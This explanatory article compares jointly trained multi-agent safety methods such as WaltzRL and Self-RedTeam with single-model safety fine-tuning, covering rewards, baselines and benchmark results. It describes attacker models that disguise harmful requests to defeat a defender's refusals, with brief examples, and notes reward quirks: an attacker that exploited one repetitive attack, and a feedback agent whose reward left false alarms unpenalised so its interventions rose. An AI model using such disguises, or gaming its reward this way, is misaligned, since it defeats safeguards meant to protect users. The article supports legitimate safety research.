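# Measuring whether joint multi-agent safety training beats single-agent safety fine-tuning

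## What is joint safety training, and what is it compared with?

Joint safety training is a family of methods that train language models to give fewer harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. Two or more models, or several copies of one model in different roles, interact during training, and at least two of those roles learn from the interaction. The ordinary alternative is single-agent safety fine-tuning, in which developers train one model alone on fixed prompts or attacks. Research groups published several joint methods in 2025 and 2026, and most reported large drops in harmful answers. How much of the drop can be attributed to the joint part of the training depends on what the researchers compared their system with.

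### Training one model to answer safely

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. It is first trained on a huge body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training that shifts those probabilities.

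*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a refusal or a safe alternative. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the older recipe, the scorer is a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of answers. The joint systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly use a judge model, which labels each answer as harmful or safe, and as a refusal or not.

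In symbols, the reinforcement-learning step looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the fixed set $D$, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is the reward. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have changed from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty for that change is.

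The set $D$ is the weak point. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the weight $(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. So a model that already handles every prompt in $D$ can learn almost nothing more from $D$, even if it would still fail on many other prompts. This is the best reason to expect that a second, learning agent could help.

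A safety-trained model can fail by answering a harmful prompt or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. As examples of harmless prompts that a model might refuse, *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives "How can I steal someone's heart?", and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request for instructions to kill a Linux process. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses, and benign compliance is the share it answers.

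A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to this from testing LLM-LAT, an existing safety-training method, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method removed nearly all harmful answers, but compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

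For this reason, rewards in this field usually cover both errors. Zhang and colleagues' conversation agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither harmful nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues score harm and refusal separately, so that refusing earns points on a harmful prompt and loses them on a harmless one. The usual goal is a Pareto improvement, which is a change that improves at least one measure and worsens none.

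### Three kinds of joint training

In a cooperative pair such as WaltzRL, built by Zhang and colleagues, a conversation agent drafts an answer and a feedback agent criticises it. If the feedback agent flags the draft as harmful or as an over-refusal, the conversation agent writes a new one. The feedback agent earns reward when its criticism raises the conversation agent's reward. Developers deploy both agents, and the user gets the revised answer.

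In an attacker-defender game, the attacker rewrites a seed prompt to provoke a bad answer, the defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model scores the result. The attacker's output replaces the fixed set $D$ in the formula above. Some seeds are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look suspicious enough to draw a refusal. Without them, the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both roles in their system, Self-RedTeam, while Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues use two separate models. In both designs only the defender is deployed, so the attacker's only lasting effect is on the defender's weights.

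The third arrangement is a team whose members all work on the user's task. *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chains together a problem analyst, a solver and a verifier. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents, either in a chain or with three analysts reporting to a synthesizer. Safety training here has to stop a harmful request, or a corrupted message from one member, from reaching the final output. The categories overlap somewhat, since *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a three-agent team against attackers that also learn, which makes the system both a team and a game. In the earlier *Evo-MARL*, mutation and selection change the attack prompts outside the reinforcement learning, and the training counts as joint because all the team's roles learn together through shared weights.

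A team of individually safe models is not always safe, which is a reason to train the team jointly. Chen and colleagues measured the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B, a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. The rate was 59% for the model alone, 82% for four copies in a chain, and 87% for four copies with a synthesizer. Neither team contained an attacker, and the model's weights were unchanged. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) similarly concludes from other tasks that an operator cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the same model alone.

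Researchers trained attackers alone before training attackers and defenders together. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for a chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions written without any special training drew 18,444 such replies. Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions that drew offensive replies from 3.7% to over 40%, but the resulting questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The chatbot itself was not trained. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues set up a two-player game in which they updated both an adversarial agent and a defensive agent over repeated rounds. They gave the adversary a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones to keep it from relying on a single type of attack.

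### The comparison arms

An arm is one version of an experiment, and researchers compare results across arms. Five arms matter for judging joint training, and each removes a different component.

| Arm | What happens in it | What joint training shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | The starting model answers alone, with no further training | The whole procedure has some effect |
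| One model trained alone | The same starting model learns from the same reward, with no second agent | Interaction adds something to ordinary safety fine-tuning |
| Frozen partner | The other agent is present during training but does not learn | The partner's learning matters, beyond its presence |
| Separate training, then combination | Each agent trains by itself and researchers assemble the system afterwards | Learning together matters, beyond having several trained agents |
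| Untrained partner at answering time | An untrained second agent reviews the answers of an untrained first | Training matters, beyond giving each answer a second look |

The "untrained" models in these papers are almost all off-the-shelf chat models that their developers had already tuned for safety, so the base-model arm measures what the new procedure adds to that earlier tuning. They are also small, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far below the strongest models of late 2026. A gain over a small model with weak defences may not carry over to a large one with better defences.

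Comparison with the untrained base model is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan and colleagues make only this comparison. Training evidently helped their team of 1.5-billion-parameter models, whose attack success rate fell from 69% to 48% on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. But the untrained team had none of the reward, attack prompts or reinforcement learning, and one model trained alone with all of those might have improved just as much.

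The case for joint training rests mostly on comparisons with one model trained alone on the same reward, and the published versions of this baseline are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues train a model on the conversation agent's reward with no feedback agent. Liu and colleagues train a defender on a static set of attacks, an arm they call Defender-Only and liken to standard safety post-training. In Wen and colleagues' No-Game arm, the defender trains on harmful prompts in their original wording. The jointly trained defender's lead over No-Game could therefore come from seeing disguised prompts at all or from seeing the disguises change.

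Training with a frozen partner separates these two, at least when the frozen attacker is competent. Wen and colleagues train their attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies and, in this arm, then freeze it. The fixed attacker of Paulus and colleagues has learned only to write in the right format and was never rewarded for successful attacks, so a difference between their arms could reflect the attacker's skill as much as its ability to adapt. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, the nearest equivalent is a fixed pool of attack prompts with no attacking model. In WaltzRL, the conversation agent is frozen while the feedback agent keeps learning. This tests whether the agent that writes the answers also needs to learn, not whether an attacker must keep changing.

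Training agents separately and then combining them is a comparison condition used mostly in studies of teams. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan and colleagues compare defenders trained together with defenders trained individually. Chen and colleagues test a related condition. Their method lets each agent update its own copy of the shared weights and then brings the copies back into agreement, and one version omits the agreement step. This removes coordination between the agents' updates, which is not quite the same as removing their practice with one another.

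Comparing against a model with an untrained partner added at answering time only makes sense if the partner is still used after training. In an attacker-defender game the partner is dropped after training, so this comparison does not apply. For a cooperative pair the comparison is essential, because a second agent may catch bad drafts without any training. For a team, the equivalent baseline is the untrained team, but using it alone can mislead. In Chen and colleagues' test, the untrained team was less safe than a single copy of the same model. Training could make such a team much safer and still leave it less safe than one model answering alone, so a fair test needs both baselines.

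### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory trains a cooperative pair and tests it and four other arms on 1,000 harmful prompts. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Arm (invented data) | Harmful answers out of 1,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 400 | 40% |
| Base model with an untrained feedback agent | 250 | 25% |
| One model trained alone on the same reward | 90 | 9% |
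| That trained model with an untrained feedback agent | 70 | 7% |
| Jointly trained pair | 60 | 6% |

Joint training cuts the attack success rate by 34 percentage points compared with the base model, which removes 85% of the harmful answers. Single-agent safety fine-tuning cuts it by 31 points, so joint training leads by 3 points. That lead shrinks to 1 point if the single trained model has an untrained feedback agent to check its drafts.

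A drop of three percentage points, from 9% to 6%, can still be worth having. It removes a third of the remaining harmful answers, which would mean 30,000 fewer per million harmful requests. But it is a much smaller claim than 85%, and easier to overturn. If the lone model refuses 8% of harmless prompts and the pair refuses 12%, the pair is safer but also more obstructive. A slightly heavier penalty for harmful answers might have brought the lone model to the same rates without a second agent.

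The fourth row of the table, a model trained alone and then given an untrained partner, is easy to overlook. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report results for a model trained alone and for an untrained pair, but not for this combination. The closest setup they include there is the model trained alone plus Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier. Llama Guard can only turn an answer into a refusal, whereas a feedback agent can also lead the model to answer a request it first refused.

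## Do two cooperating agents trained together beat one model trained on the same reward?

Two cooperating agents beat the single model in the most direct published test. Zhang and colleagues, who presented WaltzRL at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone and two copies as a cooperative pair, with the same reward for the lone model and the agent in the pair that answers. The pair gave harmful answers to 3.7% of attack prompts on average, against 12.2% for the lone model, and refused 7.6% of harmless prompts, against 8.6%. It is much less clear that the pair did better because its members learned together, because the pair can also check and rewrite an answer before the user sees it, which the lone model cannot do.

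### How WaltzRL works

Both agents begin as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf chat model, and at first only their instructions differ. The conversation agent is instructed to make its answers as effective as possible while staying safe. The feedback agent's longer instructions list 14 categories of forbidden content, from violent crime to false voting information, but allow analysis, history and news reporting on any of these subjects.

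The conversation agent drafts an answer. The feedback agent reads the prompt and the draft, then writes its reasoning, two true-or-false labels ("unsafe" and "over-refusal") and advice. If both labels are false, the user gets the draft unchanged. If either is true, the conversation agent receives the advice, without the labels or the reasoning, and writes a new answer. The design allows several rounds, but Zhang and colleagues stopped at one.

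In one of their examples, a user asks for legitimate ways to disguise a source of income, and the draft refuses outright. The feedback agent labels this an over-refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, which the revision does. In another, the user sets a request for password-cracking code in a scene from the television series *Mr. Robot*, and the draft supplies the code. The feedback agent labels it unsafe, and the revision gives a history of the technique instead. In a third, the user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, and the pair's final answer is a balanced overview of opinions about conservation. Zhang and colleagues count this as a refusal turned into compliance, but the example is less convincing because the answer doesn't really address the question.

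During training a judge model, WildGuard, decides whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. These verdicts set the conversation agent's reward $R_c$, which is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in $R_c$ between the answer $c_t$ that it criticised and the next answer $c_{t+1}$. Zhang and colleagues call this the Dynamic Improvement Reward:

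$$R_{\text{DIR}}=R_c(c_{t+1})-R_c(c_t)$$

It equals $+1$ when the revision repairs a bad draft, $-1$ when it spoils a good one, and 0 when nothing changes. The feedback agent's full reward also depends on whether its two labels match the judge's and whether its output has the right format:

$$R_{\text{feedback}}=\alpha\,R_{\text{DIR}}\,R_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{label}}+\gamma\,R_{\text{format}}$$

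The weights are $\alpha=0.65$, $\gamma=0.1$, and $\lambda=0.25$ in the first stage of training and 0 in the second.

Suppose a draft explains how to commit a burglary, so its reward is 0. The feedback agent correctly labels it unsafe and not an over-refusal, and the revised answer is safe, with a reward of 1. The improvement is $1-0=1$. Taking the label and format rewards as 1 when correct and 0 when not, the feedback agent earns $0.65+0.25+0.1=1.00$ in the first stage and $0.65+0.1=0.75$ in the second. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

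| What happens | $R_{\text{DIR}}$ | $R_{\text{label}}$ | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad draft, correct labels, revision repairs it | +1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad draft, correct labels, revision still bad | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad draft, wrong labels, revision good anyway | +1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good draft, correctly left alone | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good draft, wrongly flagged, revision spoils it | −1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

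Multiplying by the label reward means that a feedback agent that misjudges the draft gets no credit for a lucky repair. When Zhang and colleagues removed this condition, the labels became less accurate, as the third row shows.

The condition has a side effect, shown in the last two rows. A good draft should get two "false" labels, so a feedback agent that flags it has mislabelled it, and the resulting zero cancels the penalty for making the answer worse. In the second stage, a harmful false alarm therefore gets the same reward as correctly staying silent. The measured behaviour is consistent with this. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the feedback agent intervened on 29.9% of prompts after the first stage and 43.1% after the second, even though the drafts' rewards were rising in the meantime.

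Zhang and colleagues train in two stages because the conversation agent's drafts are mostly fine late in training, which would leave the feedback agent few faults to learn from. In the first stage, they freeze the conversation agent while the feedback agent learns the output format and the labels. In the second stage, they train both agents and drop the separate label reward, since a feedback agent that sees mostly good drafts could learn to earn that reward by never finding a fault.

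In the second stage, the conversation agent is randomly assigned either to write a first draft from the prompt alone or to write a revision from the prompt, the draft and the feedback. Each agent's update uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that standardises rewards over the whole batch instead of over a group of answers to one prompt. Half the training prompts are attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and half are harmless prompts from OR-Bench's larger training collection.

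*A²Safe* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to questions about images, using critique, revision and an improvement-based reward. WaltzRL's feedback agent has to read every draft to decide whether to intervene, whereas A²Safe has a small router that estimates how risky and uncertain each case is and sends only the doubtful ones for criticism.

### The comparison with one model trained alone

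The most important baseline is the model trained alone, which Zhang and colleagues call single-model RL. At test time, its first answer is final. The table below gives their results, in percentages, for this model, the pair and five other arms. Lower is better throughout.

| Arm | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Average attack success | OR-Bench refusals | FORTRESS harmless refusals | Average over-refusal |
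|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 45.3 | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Base model with Llama Guard 4 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| Model trained alone | 13.2 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Model trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Untrained pair | 19.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
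| Base model given the judge's labels | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| WaltzRL pair | 4.6 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

WaltzRL, which trains two agents together, cuts average attack success by 22.8 percentage points compared with the base model. Training one model alone cuts it by 14.3 points, about 63% as much. WaltzRL cuts over-refusal by 18.1 points, and the single model cuts it by 17.1 points, about 94% as much.

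The remaining safety gap is large in relative terms, with the lone model giving more than three times as many harmful answers as the pair. A developer who mainly wants to avoid harmful answers would have good reason to prefer the pair, whatever produced the difference.

About two thirds of the pair's lead comes from FORTRESS, a set of prompts about national security and public safety. The pair leads by 16.6 points on FORTRESS and by 8.6 on WildJailbreak. StrongREJECT, the third dataset in the equally weighted average, contributes almost nothing because the base model already gave no harmful answers to its prompts.

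Another difference is that WildJailbreak supplied training prompts and FORTRESS did not. The model trained alone removed 66% of the base model's harmful answers on WildJailbreak but only 44% on FORTRESS. The pair removed 88% on WildJailbreak and 85% on FORTRESS. The lone model's safety gains carried over rather poorly to an unfamiliar source of prompts, while the pair's hardly shrank.

Some of WaltzRL's advantage on FORTRESS may come from giving a second agent written guidelines and having it check the draft, rather than from better generalisation through joint training. Even the untrained pair had an attack success rate of 17.0%, lower than the trained lone model's 22.8%. The feedback agent can compare a draft with a written list of forbidden content, which the conversation agent's instructions lack, so it does not need to have seen similar prompts in training.

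The pair's one-point average lead on over-refusal comes entirely from OR-Bench, where it refuses 9.9% of prompts and the lone model refuses 11.9%. On FORTRESS's harmless prompts, the lone model is level or slightly better, refusing 5.2% against the pair's 5.4%. The base model refused only 6.0% of these, so neither method had much to improve. The pair is a Pareto improvement over the lone model on the averages, though not quite on every dataset. All seven arms were tested on prompt lists fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the pair to future work.

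### What the second agent contributes

A much simpler second component makes the lone model almost as safe as the pair. Adding Llama Guard 4, a classifier that replaces suspect answers with refusals, lowers the lone model's attack success rate to 5.3%, within 1.6 points of WaltzRL's. But it also raises over-refusal from 8.6% to 14.9%, almost twice WaltzRL's rate. So a feedback agent improves on a filter mostly by letting harmless requests through or reversing refusals of them.

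Advice helps even without training. Two untrained copies of Llama, one drafting and one criticising, cut average attack success to 13.4% and over-refusal to 12.7%. That attack success rate is nearly as low as a single trained model's. However, the advice also turned some correct refusals into harmful answers on StrongREJECT, where the base model had none and the untrained pair had 3.8%. The untrained feedback agent also flagged 42.6% of answers to ordinary requests unrelated to safety, compared with 6.7% for the trained one.

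Specific advice on how to answer safely was more useful for over-refusal than stock advice based on perfect labels, even though the critic giving the specific advice was often mistaken. In the arm with the judge's labels, Zhang and colleagues turned WildGuard's verdict on each of the base model's answers into a stock sentence, such as an instruction to avoid over-refusing, and the base model then revised its answer. Attack success fell to 7.0%, well below the untrained pair's 13.4%. But over-refusal on OR-Bench was 28.2%, against 18.3% for the untrained pair, whose feedback agent labelled only 63.9% of the OR-Bench drafts correctly. Both arms used the same untrained model as the conversation agent.

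Training did not make the feedback agent a good detector either. In the finished WaltzRL system, it labelled 60.6% of OR-Bench drafts correctly. Any refusal it missed would have reached the user, but only 9.9% of final answers were refusals, so most of the 39.4% it got wrong were probably false alarms. After a false alarm, the conversation agent must usually have written an acceptable second answer. The reward doesn't penalize false alarms, but this is therefore less damaging than it looks, at least for refusals.

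Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without its second stage, so that only the feedback agent was trained. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 11.7%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained alone and 4.6% for the full system. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 35.1%, compared with 11.9% for the model trained alone and 9.9% for the full system. With an untrained conversation agent, the system was therefore about as safe against these attacks as the model trained alone, but far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

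Zhang and colleagues take the gap between this version and the full system as evidence that collaborative training helps. But removing the stage also removes half of the training prompts and the switch to the second reward, so the effect of joint learning is hard to isolate. This version's OR-Bench result is also worse than the untrained pair's 18.3%, which suggests that the feedback agent performs poorly after the first stage alone.

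A minor experiment in the appendix may be the most informative of these. Zhang and colleagues trained the conversation agent only on first drafts. Its training was very close to the lone model's, except that a feedback agent was learning alongside it. The resulting pair had an average attack success rate of 3.7%, the same as full WaltzRL, and an over-refusal rate of 8.6%, the same as the lone model. When the conversation agent was trained only on revisions, the rates were 5.8% and 9.2%.

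So the conversation agent apparently does not have to learn how to take advice for the pair to be safer, but it does need a competent critic when it answers. Practice at revising reduced over-refusal by about one point, which is WaltzRL's entire average lead over the single model on that measure.

The training curves are consistent with this. The reward for first drafts rises during the second stage, so the conversation agent is improving by itself, but at the end of training the revised answers still score notably higher than the drafts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback adds something beyond single-model RL. That is reasonable, but the curves cannot show whether the critic had to learn alongside the conversation agent to provide this benefit. The main results only include scores for the two agents together. Testing the trained conversation agent alone on the same test prompts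 would show how much of the improvement is in its weights.

### The two missing arms

The first missing arm is the lone trained model with a separately trained feedback agent attached. It would have the same setup as WaltzRL at answering time and differ only in that the two agents weren't trained together. Zhang and colleagues already have a conversation agent trained without a partner and a feedback agent trained on a frozen conversation agent, so they would only need to combine the two and run the test prompts.

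Adding an untrained feedback agent to the base model roughly halved both attack success and over-refusal. If it did the same for the single trained model, a crude estimate is that attack success would fall from 12.2% to about 6.2% and over-refusal from 8.6% to about 4.2%. That pair would be somewhat less safe than WaltzRL but would over-refuse less. A trained feedback agent should reduce harmful answers further.

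The estimate could be too favorable, since the errors that survive training may be harder to catch. Llama Guard removed 66% of the base model's harmful answers and 57% of the trained model's, which suggests that the remaining errors are only moderately harder to catch. The over-refusal figure is more doubtful, because a critic has fewer errors to fix in a well-trained model but just as many chances to introduce new ones. On FORTRESS's harmless prompts, where the base model refused little, the untrained feedback agent raised refusals from 6.0% to 7.0%.

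There are also reasons to expect joint learning to do better. A feedback agent trained on the base model's drafts would have seen mostly crude faults. When paired with a better conversation agent, it might miss subtle faults and flag answers that are fine. Zhang and colleagues describe their feedback agent as adapted to one particular conversation agent, and leave one that works with any model to future work.

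Experiments outside safety support this worry. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that final performance fell when a critic stopped learning while the agent it advised continued. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the version with the frozen critic did well early but was overtaken later, as the agent's remaining mistakes became more fine-grained.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran a similar comparison on writing and research tasks. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for one fixed model, and it gave more useful feedback than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. Updating the critic and the writing model in turn worked better than keeping the critic static, and raised the writing model's score on one benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72. Part of that gain may come from training the writing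 model rather than from updating the critic. Essays can also go wrong in many more ways than the two that WaltzRL's labels cover, so updating the critic may help more with essays than with safety. These results make it plausible that joint learning improves safety, but they give little indication of how much.

The comparison also lacks an arm in which the single trained model revises its own drafts. WaltzRL's pair writes a second answer whenever the feedback agent flags the first, which happened on 48.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, while the single model gets only one attempt. A second attempt might have produced some of the pair's corrections even without feedback from another agent.

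The Dynamic Improvement Reward cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the revision only with the draft, not with what the conversation agent would have written if simply asked to try again. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for critics in general: a capable model may improve its answer without following the feedback. In their tests, a judge rated larger critics' feedback more highly, but the revisions were hardly better. Larger revising models gained substantially more from identical criticism. This suggests that the revising model matters more than the critic, at least on writing tasks. Results from 8-billion-parameter agents may therefore not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, which may need less help to correct themselves.

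A single model can also do its checking before it answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before its answer. On harmful prompts, one reward encourages the reasoning to explore what a harmful response would involve, up to a cap, and another requires the final answer to be safe. This is meant to help the model tell dangerous prompts from ones that only look dangerous. The model had the best balance of safety and refusal among the open models of its class and size tested, and did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method. Kim and Kumar did not compare it with a pair of cooperating agents.

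Kim and Kumar's other experiments suggest that a good self-revision arm would need careful design. In four existing models, the reasoning about harmful prompts rarely explored anything unsafe, and when it did, the answer tended to become unsafe too. A single reward for the reasoning and answer together also failed to teach the model to explore and then recover, so they had to reward the two separately. Just telling the lone Llama model to check its work would therefore be a weak control. A stronger control would train it on both drafts and revisions, as WaltzRL does with its conversation agent, and show it the same 14 categories of forbidden content.

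## Does training against self-generated, changing attacks beat training on a fixed set?

Training against self-generated, changing attacks usually works better on disguised harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues trained five models both on a fixed set of prompts and in their self-play system, Self-RedTeam. In all five cases, self-play led to fewer harmful answers on the two main sets of disguised requests, but slightly more refusals of harmless prompts. However, the fixed set seems to have contained only undisguised requests, so the result shows that training on disguised prompts helps, but not that the disguises have to keep changing.

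### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu and colleagues released Self-RedTeam in June 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. One model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each round starts with a seed prompt from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are harmless requests of similar form, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

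The attacker writes out its reasoning, then revises the seed prompt to provoke a bad answer. The defender sees the revised prompt but not the attacker's reasoning, writes its own private reasoning, and answers.

The judge model, WildGuard, then labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels set the defender's reward for harm and its reward for refusal, and the attacker receives the negative of both. Wen and colleagues use nearly the same rewards in MAGIC, with a weight of 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal. Those weights give the following totals:

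| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

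On a harmful prompt, a flat refusal earns three times as much reward as a safe alternative. On a harmless prompt, refusing earns less than answering but more than zero.

An attacker with a harmless seed could get a higher reward by making the prompt harmful. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues add a faithfulness reward, which is positive if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same harmful or harmless label as the seed and negative otherwise. This reward depends only on the label, so the topic can drift. In one example, the attacker turned a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about a "cryptic prophecy" that triggered Cambodia's civil war. Both roles also get a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

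The refusal reward depends on how the judge labels the rewritten prompt, so if a disguise fools both the judge and the defender, the defender loses reward for refusing. MAGIC instead uses the seed's known label, which a disguise cannot change.

At each training step, the model plays a batch of rounds, and REINFORCE++ updates the shared weights using both roles' results. Liu and colleagues standardise the attacker's and defender's rewards separately, which they found particularly important for performance. The attacker rewrites half the seeds, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore sees equal shares of plain harmful, plain harmless, rewritten harmful and rewritten harmless prompts. The main version also adds supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers from the starting model, to preserve conversational ability.

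### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. An attacker policy $\pi_A$ chooses a prompt $y_A$, a defender policy $\pi_D$ chooses an answer $y_D$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a bare refusal scores 0. Write $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ for the average score when the two policies play each other. The attacker tries to lower it and the defender tries to raise it:

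$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, even prompts that the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium would also be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 against any attacker by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that neither player can gain by changing strategy.

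The theorem describes an end point, and Liu and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that training will reach it. By late in training, their defender gave harmless answers to nearly 100% of its own attacker's prompts, yet the finished models, even with supervised data, still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's test attacks.

The guarantee also defines "safe" by the reward model's score, so a harmful answer that the model scores as safe does not violate the theorem. The idealised game leaves out the rewards for format and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues treat these as constraints on which policies are allowed, so the guarantee covers only attackers that obey them.

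A defender that is safe at equilibrium is not necessarily useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium if the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer earns more than a refusal. In Self-RedTeam's training, the harmless seeds and the refusal reward work against this outcome, but they don't always prevent a move towards it. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play with Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of that dataset's harmless prompts.

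Wen and colleagues object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models normally sample their answers at random. Suppose a prompt has a safe, helpful answer that scores 1 and a dangerous answer that scores −1. A defender that gives the safe answer 60% of the time averages $0.6-0.4=0.2$ on this prompt. If the attacker can hold the score to 0 with other prompts, sending this one would only raise the defender's score. Since the prompt is never sent, the defender's answers to it don't affect its score, and the pair can be at equilibrium even though the defender would answer this prompt dangerously 40% of the time. The gap exists only for prompts where some safe answer scores above zero. Where refusing is the best option, any chance of an unsafe answer would bring the average below zero.

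Wen and colleagues close the gap by using a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to each prompt separately:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A,y_D)\big]\quad\text{for every }y_A$$

An optimal defender gives only answers that earn the highest available reward for the prompt. That reward is at least 0, because a refusal or another safe fallback always earns at least 0. Every answer the defender might give is therefore safe according to the reward model.

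This stronger conclusion requires a much stronger assumption, that the defender is already optimal on every prompt anyone could write. The proof does not use the attacker, so it would apply equally to a model trained alone that was optimal on every prompt. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and approximate it by training the defender and attacker in turn. The theorems give a developer reason to want an attacker that searches widely, but they do not show that self-play gets closer to safety than a good fixed set of attacks.

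Both theorems also assume that the two players can change their policies independently, which isn't true when they share weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weakens the attacker. After a successful defence, the update to the shared weights makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely, and each change can affect the other role.

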